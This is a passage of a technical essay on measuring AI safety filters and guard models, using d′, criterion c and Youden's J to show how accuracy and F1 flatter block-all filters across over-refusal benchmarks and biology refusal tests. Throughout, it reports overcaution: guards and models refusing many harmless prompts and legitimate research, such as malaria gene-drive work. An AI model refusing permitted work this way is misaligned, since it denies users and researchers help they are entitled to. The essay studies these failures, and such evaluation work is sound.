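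The second filter catches more harmful items, but only because its threshold is low. The model predicts that if the operator raised the threshold until c was zero, this filter would catch 70% of harmful items and block 30% of harmless ones. No threshold would make it discriminate as well as the first filter.

The same arithmetic clarifies the worst case that Shire and Kim found. The update made the filter far readier to block, with c dropping from 1.29 to 0.11. If anything, the filter became a little worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, as d′ fell from 2.06 to 1.84, in line with the slight fall in the area. J still rose from 0.39 to 0.64 because the filter blocked more readily.

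A single accuracy figure can hide a difference in criterion. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models decide whether to use a tool. Two models had balanced accuracies (the average of the detection rate and the specificity) of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Further training shifted the criterion of four models without a significant change in their sensitivity. Dong and colleagues caution that the criterion measure c depends on the mix of examples in a benchmark, and that values from different benchmarks are not comparable.

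**Rates of exactly 0 or 1 need care.** The value of z(1) is infinite, so for a filter that blocks everything d′ is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The usual correction adds half a block to each count and one item to each total:

H = (harmful items blocked + 0.5) / (harmful items + 1)

F = (harmless items blocked + 0.5) / (harmless items + 1)

A block-all filter should get a d′ of zero, and it does if the two sets are the same size, because its corrected rate is then the same for both. If the sizes differ, the corrected rates differ too, and d′ is not zero.

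| Harmful items | Harmless items | d′ of a block-all filter | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 0 | −2.88 |
| 600 | 250 | 0.27 | −3.01 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.31 | −2.64 |
| 8 | 20 | −0.39 | −1.79 |

With 1,000 harmful and 20 harmless items, a filter that blocks everything would score higher than the second filter above, even though the second filter discriminates a little. The criterion, c, also varies with the sizes of the sets. The correction can therefore bias c when the rates are 0 or 1, although *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model judges damaged buildings, states that it cannot because it treats both rates alike. Anyone reporting d′ should also give the raw counts, so that readers can spot a rate of exactly 0 or 1.

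### Dummy filters

Many papers on guard classifiers report accuracy or F1, and both can flatter a blanket refuser. F1 combines precision, which is the share of blocked items that are harmful, with recall, which is another name for the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a share p of the test items is harmful, a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 1, a precision of p, an accuracy of p and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). Its F1 is therefore 0.67 when half the items are harmful and 0.95 when 90% are. *FearCaut-Qwen* similarly notes that if a benchmark contains many unsafe buildings, a model that is readier to call buildings unsafe can improve its recall, accuracy and F1 without discriminating any better.

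The simplest protection is to score a few dummy filters on the same items and report their results beside the real filter's. The table below shows this for a hypothetical test with 900 harmful and 100 harmless items. The random filter blocks 77% of all items, as the real filter does, but chooses them at random.

| Filter | H | F | Accuracy | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real filter | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
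| Block-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Pass-all | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, same block rate | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Keyword list | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

The real filter is good, yet block-all scores higher on both accuracy and F1. Even random blocking gets an F1 of 0.83, which could look respectable if a paper reported only F1.

The keyword list, which blocks every prompt containing "bomb" or "poison", discriminates to some extent, so its J is above zero. A guard classifier that does no better than the list may be reacting to the same words. The list needs to be final before the test, or its author could tune it to look weak. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, set its list of keywords and text patterns in advance, left it unchanged, and reported the list's results as a lower bound.

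Published filters can behave almost like the block-all filter in the table. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a detector from the company Deepset that caught 99.8% of attacks and also blocked 82.4% of harmless inputs. On the hypothetical test set above, those rates would give it an F1 of 0.96, the highest in the table. On everyday traffic, where harmful requests are rare, nearly everything it blocked would be harmless.

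### What a stricter system prompt changes

A system prompt is the standing instruction a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Making it stricter is an easy way to raise the refusal rate. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used d′ and c to measure the effects of such changes.

The study used 72 system prompts in eight families, with three levels of clarity and three wordings at each level. For example, "Answer" prompts told the model to answer directly when possible, and "Refuse" prompts put preventing harm first. Vague prompts only named a priority, explicit prompts also stated when it applied, and prompts at the third level added a fallback for doubtful cases. Thirteen models received the same requests under every prompt. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a correct block, and refusing a safe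 one counted as a false block. Any other reply, including a question to the user, counted as a pass.

The table gives effect sizes as partial η² (eta squared). Partial η² is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

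Models differed greatly in how well they discriminated. Prompts affected the criterion (c) much more than discriminability (d′). A lower c means a model is readier to refuse. Average c was 0.553 under Answer prompts and 0.302 under Refuse prompts, and all 13 models were readier to refuse under Refuse prompts. c also fell from 0.506 at the vague prompt level to 0.363 at the level with a fallback, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41.

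The effect sizes for prompt family somewhat exaggerate how much more the prompts changed the criterion, c, than d′. Average d′ was 2.46 under Answer prompts and 2.25 under "Evidence" prompts, which told the model to answer only with enough support. That difference of 0.21 is nearly as large as the 0.25 difference in c between Answer and Refuse prompts, and both are in standard deviations of the score. But c is half the sum of two z-values, while d′ is the full difference between them, so random error in c is only about half as large and the same shift produces a larger partial η². The conclusion is better supported by the fact that c shifted in the same direction in every model, while d′ did not.

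The models were tested on very different numbers of requests. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 28 to 30. When they repeated the analysis on 28 requests that all the models had answered, prompt family still affected c more than d′ (0.215 against 0.060). But only eight of those 28 requests were unsafe, so one request can change the detection rate by 12.5 points. The study is therefore decent evidence about the average effect of prompts, but weak evidence about how the frontier models rank.

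A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies. One human rater checked 105 of them and agreed with the final label on 69%, though agreement on refusals was higher, at 18 of 21. All the safe requests came from XSTest, while two-thirds of the unsafe ones in the large set came from HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. Some of the measured discriminability may therefore reflect differences in style between the two collections.

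The study concerns models that refuse by themselves, and its result may not apply to a language model used as a separate guard. *When Benchmarks Lie* compared four prompts for a model that judged whether an input contained an attack. With one prompt, the judge caught 11% of indirect injections and had a false-block rate of 1.4%. With another, it caught 93% and had a false-block rate of 18.9%. These rates give a d′ of 0.97 for the first prompt and 2.36 for the second, so the prompt greatly changed discriminability as well as the criterion. Each developer has to measure whether a new prompt has improved a filter or only made it stricter.

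### When the equal-variance model does not fit

The formula for d′ assumes that harmful and harmless scores are equally spread out. This is doubtful, because harmful requests may well be more varied, ranging from blunt demands to elaborate disguises. If a filter gives scores, the assumption can be tested by plotting z(H) against z(F) for many thresholds. If it holds, the plot should be a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, did this for three language models, using their confidence to separate right answers to factual questions from wrong ones. The slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84, so the two groups of scores had clearly different spreads. The task was not refusal, but there is no obvious reason to expect the assumption to hold better for filters.

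When a filter's scores for harmful and harmless items have unequal spreads, moving the threshold changes d′. A filter with a slope of 0.6 might catch 54% of harmful items at a false-block rate of 1%, for a d′ of 2.43. At a false-block rate of 20%, the same filter would catch 84%, for a d′ of 1.84. An evaluator would take the lower d′ for a loss of discriminability, although only the threshold had changed.

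If the slope in the system-prompt study were 0.6, the gap in c between Answer and Refuse prompts would by itself create a gap of about 0.13 in d′. Part of the small effect of prompt family on d′ could therefore be an artefact, which would strengthen the conclusion that prompts mainly move the criterion. The same slope would also have lowered d′ for clearer prompts by about 0.07, which could have hidden a small real benefit.

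The detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested departs much further from the equal-variance model. Under that model, areas under the ROC curve of 0.942 and 0.918 would correspond to detection rates of about 73% and 55% at the false-block rates they measured. The actual detection rates were 11.4% and 0.2%.

J and the raw rates don't rest on any assumption about the shape of the scores, so they belong in every report. If the evaluator has results at several thresholds, a measure called d_a allows for unequal spread. With s for the slope, it is

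d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

This measure equals d′ when the slope, s, is 1. A filter that outputs only "block" or "pass" gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which are not enough to estimate the slope. So if two such filters also differ in their criteria, a small difference in d′ is weak evidence that one discriminates better than the other.

A comparison between two filters depends less on the equal-variance assumption when the difference between them is large. For the second filter in the worked example, with H at 0.99 and F at 0.90, the equal-variance model predicts a detection rate of 27% if the operator cuts the false-block rate to 5%. With a slope of 0.52, which reflects the most unequal variances Cacioli found, the predicted rate is 79%. The first filter catches 95% at that false-block rate, so it is better under either assumption.

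## Benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful

A filter's false-block rate depends on which harmless requests the evaluator chose. Almost any filter will let through a request for a pancake recipe. Researchers have therefore built over-refusal benchmarks, which are collections of harmless requests that a crude filter might block.

### Building and scoring a benchmark

The best known benchmark of this kind is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts in ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process. Other types include requests to define an alarming term and questions about violent events in history. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. Without the unsafe prompts, a filter that passed everything would get a perfect score.

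Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Justin Cui and colleagues automated it for OR-Bench in 2024. Language models wrote harmful prompts, turned them into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and checked the results. OR-Bench has about 80,000 of these harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused. Both benchmarks are older than today's models, but evaluators still use them.

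For *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, including laws, platform rules and professional guidelines. Language models with weak safety training wrote examples that broke each rule, then rewrote them to obey the rule while keeping the same topic.

A filter that passes nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts and blocks most of the unsafe ones can't be blocking everything or reacting only to words like "kill". But XSTest has no agent tasks and no harmless prompts in disguise, so the filter could still block all of those.

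Of the 19 guards that Kang and colleagues tested on legal prompts, Llama Guard 2 had the highest detection rate, at 86.6%, but its F1 was only 0.622. If half the legal prompts were harmless, as the design intends, these figures mean it blocked about 92% of the harmless ones. On prompts about writing code, no guard had an F1 above 0.640, while blocking everything would have scored 0.667.

### Easy cases and hard cases

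In medicine, "spectrum bias" describes how the choice of cases can make a test look better than it is. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study with too narrow a range of sick or healthy people can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice.

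Many diseases are a matter of degree, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the dividing line. A study that compares very ill patients with very healthy volunteers leaves those people out. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection whose sensitivity and specificity are both 97% when researchers compare infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population they are 72% and 92%, so Youden's J falls from 0.94 to 0.64.

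Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They compared several COVID antibody tests with a more laborious laboratory method on 856 real blood samples, then repeated the analysis without the 241 samples that had intermediate results. Dropping these samples raised one test's sensitivity from 85% to 96% and its J from 0.85 to 0.95. The team had fixed the rule for dropping samples in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they did not pick the cut-off to get a dramatic result.

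Pancake recipes are easy for a filter to recognize as harmless, just as very healthy volunteers are easy for a diagnostic test to clear. Suppose 1% of harmless traffic sounds dangerous. Filters D and E treat the other 99% alike, but only E blocks everything that sounds dangerous.

| | Blocks, harmless but sounds dangerous | Blocks, other harmless requests | Everyday false-block rate | Expected blocks in 250 everyday requests |
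|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter D | 20% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7 |
| Filter E | 100% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.7 |

A test with 250 everyday harmless requests separates these filters poorly. E would pass all 250 about one time in sixteen, and D would do so slightly less than half the time. A benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous separates them easily, but D's 20% block rate on it is nearly 70 times the rate users would see. An evaluator needs both kinds of harmless request, the hard ones to show whether the filter discriminates and the everyday ones to show how often it would block users.

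The same contrast appears in Lin, Wu and colleagues' *PGuard* (2026), which presents a guard from Alibaba and compares it with existing ones. The table gives the share of prompts that each of five existing guards blocked. Alpaca contains ordinary instructions, and WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot.

| Guard | XSTest (safe prompts) | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
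| WildGuard | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| PolyGuard | 3.82% | 8.72% | 0.55% | 14.98% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 10.46% | 4.50% | 0.39% | 9.95% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.88% | 7.71% | 0.43% | 13.02% |

On Alpaca the five guards are almost indistinguishable. The two over-refusal benchmarks do separate them, but they disagree about the order. WildGuard blocked the fewest safe prompts on XSTest, yet on OR-Bench it blocked 29 times as many as YuFeng-XGuard. Someone who used only one of these benchmarks could easily pick the wrong guard. (YuFeng-XGuard also had the higher F1 on XSTest as a whole, which it could only get by catching more of the unsafe prompts.)

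The WildChat column shows that four of the five guards blocked more of this everyday traffic than of OR-Bench. Lin and colleagues treat WildChat as benign, but real users sometimes ask for harmful things, so some of these blocks are probably correct.

Harmful items can be too easy as well. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard that reads a model's replies. On replies to XSTest prompts, the guard wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless replies and missed 6.4% of harmful ones. On WildGuard's test set, it wrongly flagged 4.9% and missed 30.1%. The false-block rates are nearly the same, but J is 0.88 on XSTest and 0.65 on the WildGuard set.

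### Guard comparisons in 2026

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares current guards on 7,232 prompts from XSTest, WildGuard's test set and ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's own guards are among those tested, but Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently.

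The headline score is the average of the three F1 scores. This average is hard to interpret because a filter that blocked everything would get an F1 of 0.62 on XSTest but 0.13 on ToxicChat, which has a smaller share of harmful prompts. Artificial Analysis also charts the detection rate against specificity for each set.

The guards in this comparison also applied different rules. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight guard, stating that it is safe to mention a sensitive topic for education, news or fiction. Llama Guard used its built-in categories. If gpt-oss-safeguard does better on XSTest, the policy may be part of the reason.

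Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards on 79,331 texts. They rank the guards by recall, the share of harmful texts a guard detects, because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. That priority may well be right for many uses, but a filter that blocked everything would top their ranking. It would also have a higher F1 (0.71) than eight of the 14 guards.

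The test set includes 35,938 harmless texts. The tables don't give false-block rates, but readers can calculate them from the other figures. For a guard that only answers yes or no, the area under the ROC curve is (1 + J)/2, where J is the detection rate minus the false-block rate. J is therefore twice the area minus one, and subtracting J from the detection rate gives the false-block rate.

| Guard | Rank by recall | Detection rate | False-block rate | J |
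|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 1 | 84% | 46% | 0.38 |
| Nemotron Safety | 2 | 77% | 31% | 0.46 |
| Granite Guardian | 5 | 69% | 25% | 0.44 |
| ShieldGemma | 11 | 45% | 12% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 33% | 11% | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 13 | 25% | 7% | 0.18 |

By J, Qwen Guard drops from first to seventh. (A chart in the paper implies higher false-block rates for every guard except Qwen Guard, which would put it near the top again. The precision, accuracy and area in the tables all agree with one another, so the tables are probably right.)

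Qwen Guard's first place also depends on how its "controversial" label is counted. The guard labels texts "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a block. They report that counting it as a pass would cut the detection rate from 84% to 47% and move the guard from first to tenth. J would only rise from 0.38 to 0.40. The guard separates harmful from harmless texts about equally well either way, so the ranking mostly reflects how readily it blocks.

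In one published comparison, F1 ranked a model that flagged almost everything above a guard that was better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. *BraveGuard* (2026) presents a guard that judges the actions of agents operating a computer. On one benchmark, the guard had an F1 of 0.682, while Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, had 0.706. The published recall, F1 and accuracy imply that Llama flagged about 98% of the harmful items and 97% of the harmless ones, for a J of about 0.01. BraveGuard's J was about 0.36. The paper attributes Llama's high recall to over-predicting harm.

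A ranking can also combine test sets that include harmless items with ones that don't. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* ranks 35 guards by a combined score over 19 groups of benchmarks. It scores sets that contain only attacks by recall alone, so a guard that blocks everything gets a perfect score on them.

One remedy is to score by balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J)/2. A filter that blocks everything or passes everything then scores exactly 50%, whatever the mix of items. Plain accuracy gives the same result if the benchmark has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Neither measure helps detect a filter that blocks a whole topic if the harmless items are too unlike the harmful ones.

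### A test on biology requests

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests six guards on 33 threats and 40 legitimate research tasks. The threats include disguised pathogen genomes and attempts to evade the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Each guard classified every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. LatchBio, which wrote the benchmark, sells data-analysis software to biologists and so has a commercial interest in showing that filters obstruct research.

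| Guard | Threats caught | Legitimate tasks refused | J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 of 33 (76%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 0.21 | 60% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 of 33 (24%) | 11 of 40 (28%) | −0.03 | 48% |
| Nemotron | 3 of 33 (9%) | 5 of 40 (12%) | −0.03 | 48% |

Llama Guard 4 did best, but the 95% interval for its J runs from about zero to 0.42, so even this result could be luck. It got 43 of the 73 tasks right, and passing everything would have got 40. Nemotron let most research through and stopped almost no threats. (The post gives Nemotron an overall score of about 28%. Its own figures for threats and research imply 52%.)

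Shieldstral, a guard from Mistral, did worse than chance. It gives a score instead of a verdict, and its scores averaged 0.005 for the threats and 0.072 for the legitimate tasks. The area under its ROC curve was 0.41, so no threshold could have made it useful here.

Names seem to trigger much of the blocking. Five of the six guards refused a gene drive (a genetic change designed to spread through a population) against malaria, and five refused a toolkit for engineering *Salmonella*. Llama Guard 4's category for weapons of mass destruction fired 34 times on legitimate research and three times on threats. Llama Guard 4 caught threats mostly under "Code Interpreter Abuse", probably because they contained scripts or sequence files. Its 76% is therefore weak evidence that it recognises biological danger.

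This test is unusually hard. Many of the threats look like routine work, and much of the routine work mentions frightening diseases, so nearly every item is close to the line between harmful and harmless. LatchBio also concedes that the tasks are unlike what some of the guards were trained on. WildGuard sometimes responded to long gene sequences with repetitive gibberish instead of a verdict. The results show that these guards can't be relied on for specialist biology, but a guard that fails this test could still catch a plain request for a nerve agent.

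The share of harmless items that a guard flags can depend heavily on which items are chosen. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the lowest rate among the six guards compared. Llama Guard 4 flagged 55% of LatchBio's research tasks.

### When the label is in doubt

A refusal is a false block only if the request was correctly labelled harmless. gpt-oss-safeguard refused the malaria gene drive request. Its reasoning was that the work was defensive, but that the policy exempts defensive work only if it gives no meaningful help towards a weapon. LatchBio wrote that policy, and its wording allows this reading. LatchBio counts the refusal as a mistake, though a biosecurity specialist might not.

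The effect of wrong labels is easy to work out in a simple case. Let e be the share of "harmless" items that are really harmful, and g the share of "harmful" items that are really harmless. If the filter treats mislabelled items like other items of their true kind, then

measured false-block rate = (1 − e) × F + e × H

measured detection rate = (1 − g) × H + g × F

measured J = (1 − e − g) × true J

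If 5% of the labels are wrong in both the harmful and harmless sets, a perfect filter would have a measured false-block rate of 5% and a J of 0.90. A filter that blocks everything would still have a J of zero, so label errors of this kind can't make it look discriminating. They can, however, hide a difference of a few points between two good filters. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real label errors will tend to fall on borderline items, where filters also disagree most.

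In the study by Harsh and colleagues, every harmless text comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web snippets. An automatic tool had scored the snippets for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers labelled anything above 0.5 harmful. More than half of the harmless texts, 19,519 of 35,938, scored between 0.4 and 0.5. Many of these are presumably rude or unpleasant, and a guard that flags them may just have a slightly lower threshold.

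Harsh and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cut-offs for the labels. Qwen Guard's false-block rate, calculated from their tables, is about 25% with a cut-off of 0.3, 46% with 0.5 and 58% with 0.7, even though the guard's decisions are the same in all three cases. They consider their conclusions robust because Qwen Guard has the highest recall at every cut-off, but its false-block rate is clearly not robust to the choice of cut-off.

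These labels may also favour guards that detect rudeness. On the web snippets alone, a small toxicity classifier called EthicalEye has a J of 0.36, slightly above Qwen Guard's 0.34. But EthicalEye caught only 7% of the plainly harmful requests in HarmBench, while Qwen Guard caught all of them.

A guard can appear strict on one benchmark and lax on another. In the study of 14 guards, Google's ShieldGemma had the highest precision but missed 55% of the harmful texts. On *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark built from the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, the ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision and often flagged safe content. The studies differ in their texts, labels and share of harmful items, any of which could explain the reversal.

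### Tuning to well-known sets

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained the same kind of guard on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
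| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the dataset that supplied its training examples, and on ToxicChat the advantage was more than 13 points. A guard can gain this advantage without memorising any test prompts, because the training examples can teach it the dataset's style of prompt and definition of unsafe. A developer who trains a guard on prompts in the style of XSTest will probably get a similar advantage on XSTest, and a low false-block rate there will be weaker evidence of how the guard treats other harmless requests.

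A benchmark can also be contaminated, meaning that its test prompts have ended up in a guard's training data. XSTest has been public since 2023, and a guard that had memorised its 450 prompts could score perfectly without discriminating at all. An evaluator can check for this by writing new safe prompts of the same ten types after the guard's release, along with unsafe counterparts, and comparing the results with those on the public set. If the guard blocks 1% of the old safe prompts and 15% of equally difficult new ones, the 1% underestimates how often it blocks such requests.

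## Matched items that differ only in harm

In the earlier example, the filter that blocked all of biology had a J of 0.95 because few of the harmless requests concerned biology. If the evaluator replaces all the harmless requests with harmless questions about biology, the filter blocks every item and J drops to zero. A must-pass control can reveal a ban on a topic or format only if it belongs to that topic or format. Matched pairs ensure this because the two items in each pair are as alike as possible except for the harm.

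A filter can block both items in a pair, neither, only the harmful one or only the harmless one. With n pairs,

H = (both + harmful only) / n

F = (both + harmless only) / n

J = H − F = (harmful only − harmless only) / n

When the filter blocks both items in a pair, the two blocks cancel out, so a filter that bans whatever the items share gets no credit for blocking the harmful one.

Ordinary must-pass controls can miss such a ban even when they look demanding. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection on harmless text containing words that attackers often use, such as "ignore" and "override". One defence, StruQ, refused about 70% of these samples, including a note on how to make a program ignore whitespace. Another, SecAlign, refused at most 6.7% of the samples on general subjects but between 45% and 65% of those about computer security. Anyone who tested SecAlign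 only on the general samples would have thought the problem solved. (There were only 61 samples in all, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be luck.)

A matched pair shows only that a filter isn't reacting to what the two items share. The words that carry the harm still differ, and a filter can learn to react to them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard trained with 155,769 harmless twins of harmful prompts. Each twin keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but has a legitimate purpose. Intent still has to appear in the text somehow, and twins written by one process may share giveaway phrases, so the paper's claim that the guard can go only by intent is too strong. Test pairs should therefore come from a different source than the training pairs. *False Sense of Security* (2025) shows how much a classifier can depend on phrasing. A classifier that read a model's internal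 activations had an accuracy of 99.0% on one set of harmful prompts and 24.4% on a cleaned version of it.

### RefusalBench's triples

The main part of *RefusalBench*, the protein-design benchmark with the 15 should-refuse prompts, consists of 47 matched triples. Each triple poses the same task at three levels of biological risk:

- **Benign:** the target is an ordinary human protein.
- **Borderline:** the target comes from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's priority list.
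- **Dual-use:** the target comes from an organism on the US list of dangerous agents or one that requires the highest containment, or the UniProt protein database tags it as a toxin.

In Weidener and colleagues' example triple, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The targets are a human growth-factor receptor, a tuberculosis protein and a staphylococcal toxin. A filter that bans protein design would block all three prompts and get a J of zero.

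Weidener and colleagues ran two checks for accidental differences between the levels. A statistical test found no significant difference in prompt length, and a vocabulary check found no technical keyword that appeared at only one level. Neither check is very strong. With 47 prompts per level, the length test reports a difference only if the share of prompts below some length differs between levels by about 28 percentage points or more. The example's dual-use prompt also calls its target a "bacterial superantigen toxin (select agent)", and a filter that blocked the phrase "select agent" would catch every prompt with that label. The triples can show that a model's refusals depend on the target, but not that the model understands why the target is dangerous.

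The table gives J under two definitions. Both use the benign prompts as the harmless items, but one uses the dual-use prompts as the harmful items and the other uses the should-refuse prompts.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J with dual-use prompts | J with should-refuse prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
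| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model and barely distinguished the levels. Grok 4.20 refused less than half of all prompts and had the highest J with dual-use prompts. Its lead over Opus 4.5 is uncertain, because the 95% interval for Grok's J runs from about 0.67 to 0.91 when each prompt is counted once instead of five times.

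Claude Opus became stricter without becoming more discriminating. Opus 4.6 behaved almost identically to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign and two borderline, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. The older versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the change could not have improved detection on this test.

Averaging J across tasks can also hide a ban on one kind of task. The four Claude models refused every dual-use prompt, so their J on each task is one minus their benign refusal rate. J was 0.90 for predicting a protein's structure but only 0.16 for designing enzymes. For making proteins more stable, a task covered by only three triples, J was zero because the models refused every such request about ordinary human proteins.

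These figures date from May 2026. Weidener and colleagues' leaderboard has since added Claude Opus 4.8, Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiniMax M3, but not Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts and 100% of dual-use ones, for a J of 0.43. The comparison with older models is rough because two of the three AI judges had gone out of service and had to be replaced. The leaderboard also calculates J with the should-refuse prompts, which makes a large difference for some models. Nemotron 3 Ultra has a J of 0.93 by that calculation, but its 18% refusal rate on dual-use prompts gives about 0.18 under the paper's main definition.

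### Which refusals count as correct

The paper's main definition of J treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. This premise is weak because those prompts keep a legitimate research context. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin may be the start of an antidote. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes a request to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, and classes it as routine research because it resembles work on antivenom. The same target would count as dual-use under *RefusalBench*'s rules, so refusing the request would raise a model's score on *RefusalBench* but count as refusing legitimate research on *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

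If half of the dual-use prompts deserved an answer, a perfect filter would refuse only the other half and get a J of 0.50, while a filter that blocked every listed organism and toxin would get 1.0. Grok's refusal rate of 81.7% would then include at least 32 percentage points of wrong refusals. Weidener and colleagues accept that they can't separate correct refusals of these prompts from excessive ones with their data, and that doing so would take independent experts.

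This objection doesn't undermine the near-zero J for Kimi K2.6, because refusing 91.5% of the benign prompts is wrong however one labels the other prompts. The high scores are less certain, because they show that refusals follow a target's regulatory status, which is only a rough guide to whether a request is harmful.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's J depends heavily on which harmful items are used. The model refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts, 96.0% of the should-refuse prompts and 3.8% of the benign ones. Its J is therefore 0.132 with the dual-use prompts and 0.922 with the should-refuse prompts, which moves it from eighth place to second. This behavior is close to ideal if the policy is to help with research on dangerous organisms but refuse to make them more harmful, but it fails if the policy is to keep the public away from such research altogether. J also counts partial answers, with something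 left out or hedged, as passes, and these made up 64% of Gemini's replies to dual-use prompts.

The dual-use prompts have matched benign versions, but their labels are doubtful. The should-refuse prompts have much firmer labels but no matched versions, so a model could do well on them by reacting to blatant wording. Adding a harmless version of each should-refuse prompt, written from the same template, would solve both problems.

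The right response to some requests depends on who is asking. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 542 biology prompts in three classes. Models should refuse 249 of them for all general users and answer 144 for everyone. The remaining 149 concern dual-use research, and each is a must-block item for the public and a must-pass item for verified researchers.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Even after the August retraining, Fable 5 diverts dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic says it wants to give researchers access through separate, vetted routes. Many blocks that a biologist would call false are intended under this policy. An evaluator therefore has to specify the policy before labelling the items, and should report J for that policy.

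*BioTIER*'s results for Kimi K2.6 also differ greatly from *RefusalBench*'s. The model refused fewer than 30% of the prompts that it should refuse for the public, and answered at least about 98% of the harmless ones. Differences in the system prompt or the hosting service may explain part of the contrast. The results would also differ this way if Kimi's near-blanket refusal were confined to protein design, in which case general biology questions would have made poor must-pass controls.

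The harmless prompts in *BioTIER* are not matched to the harmful ones. They tend to be shorter and more conceptual, although ten of their 24 themes are close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that when cautious models refused harmless prompts, the prompts were mostly from these borderline themes, and interprets this as misjudgement of borderline cases rather than blanket refusal. But a ban on virology would produce the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model on the harmless prompts, refused about 24% of them. If the themes are of similar size, a ban on all ten borderline themes would have produced a refusal rate of about 42%. The lower rate is evidence against a ban on all ten, but the model could still have been refusing everything in a few of them.

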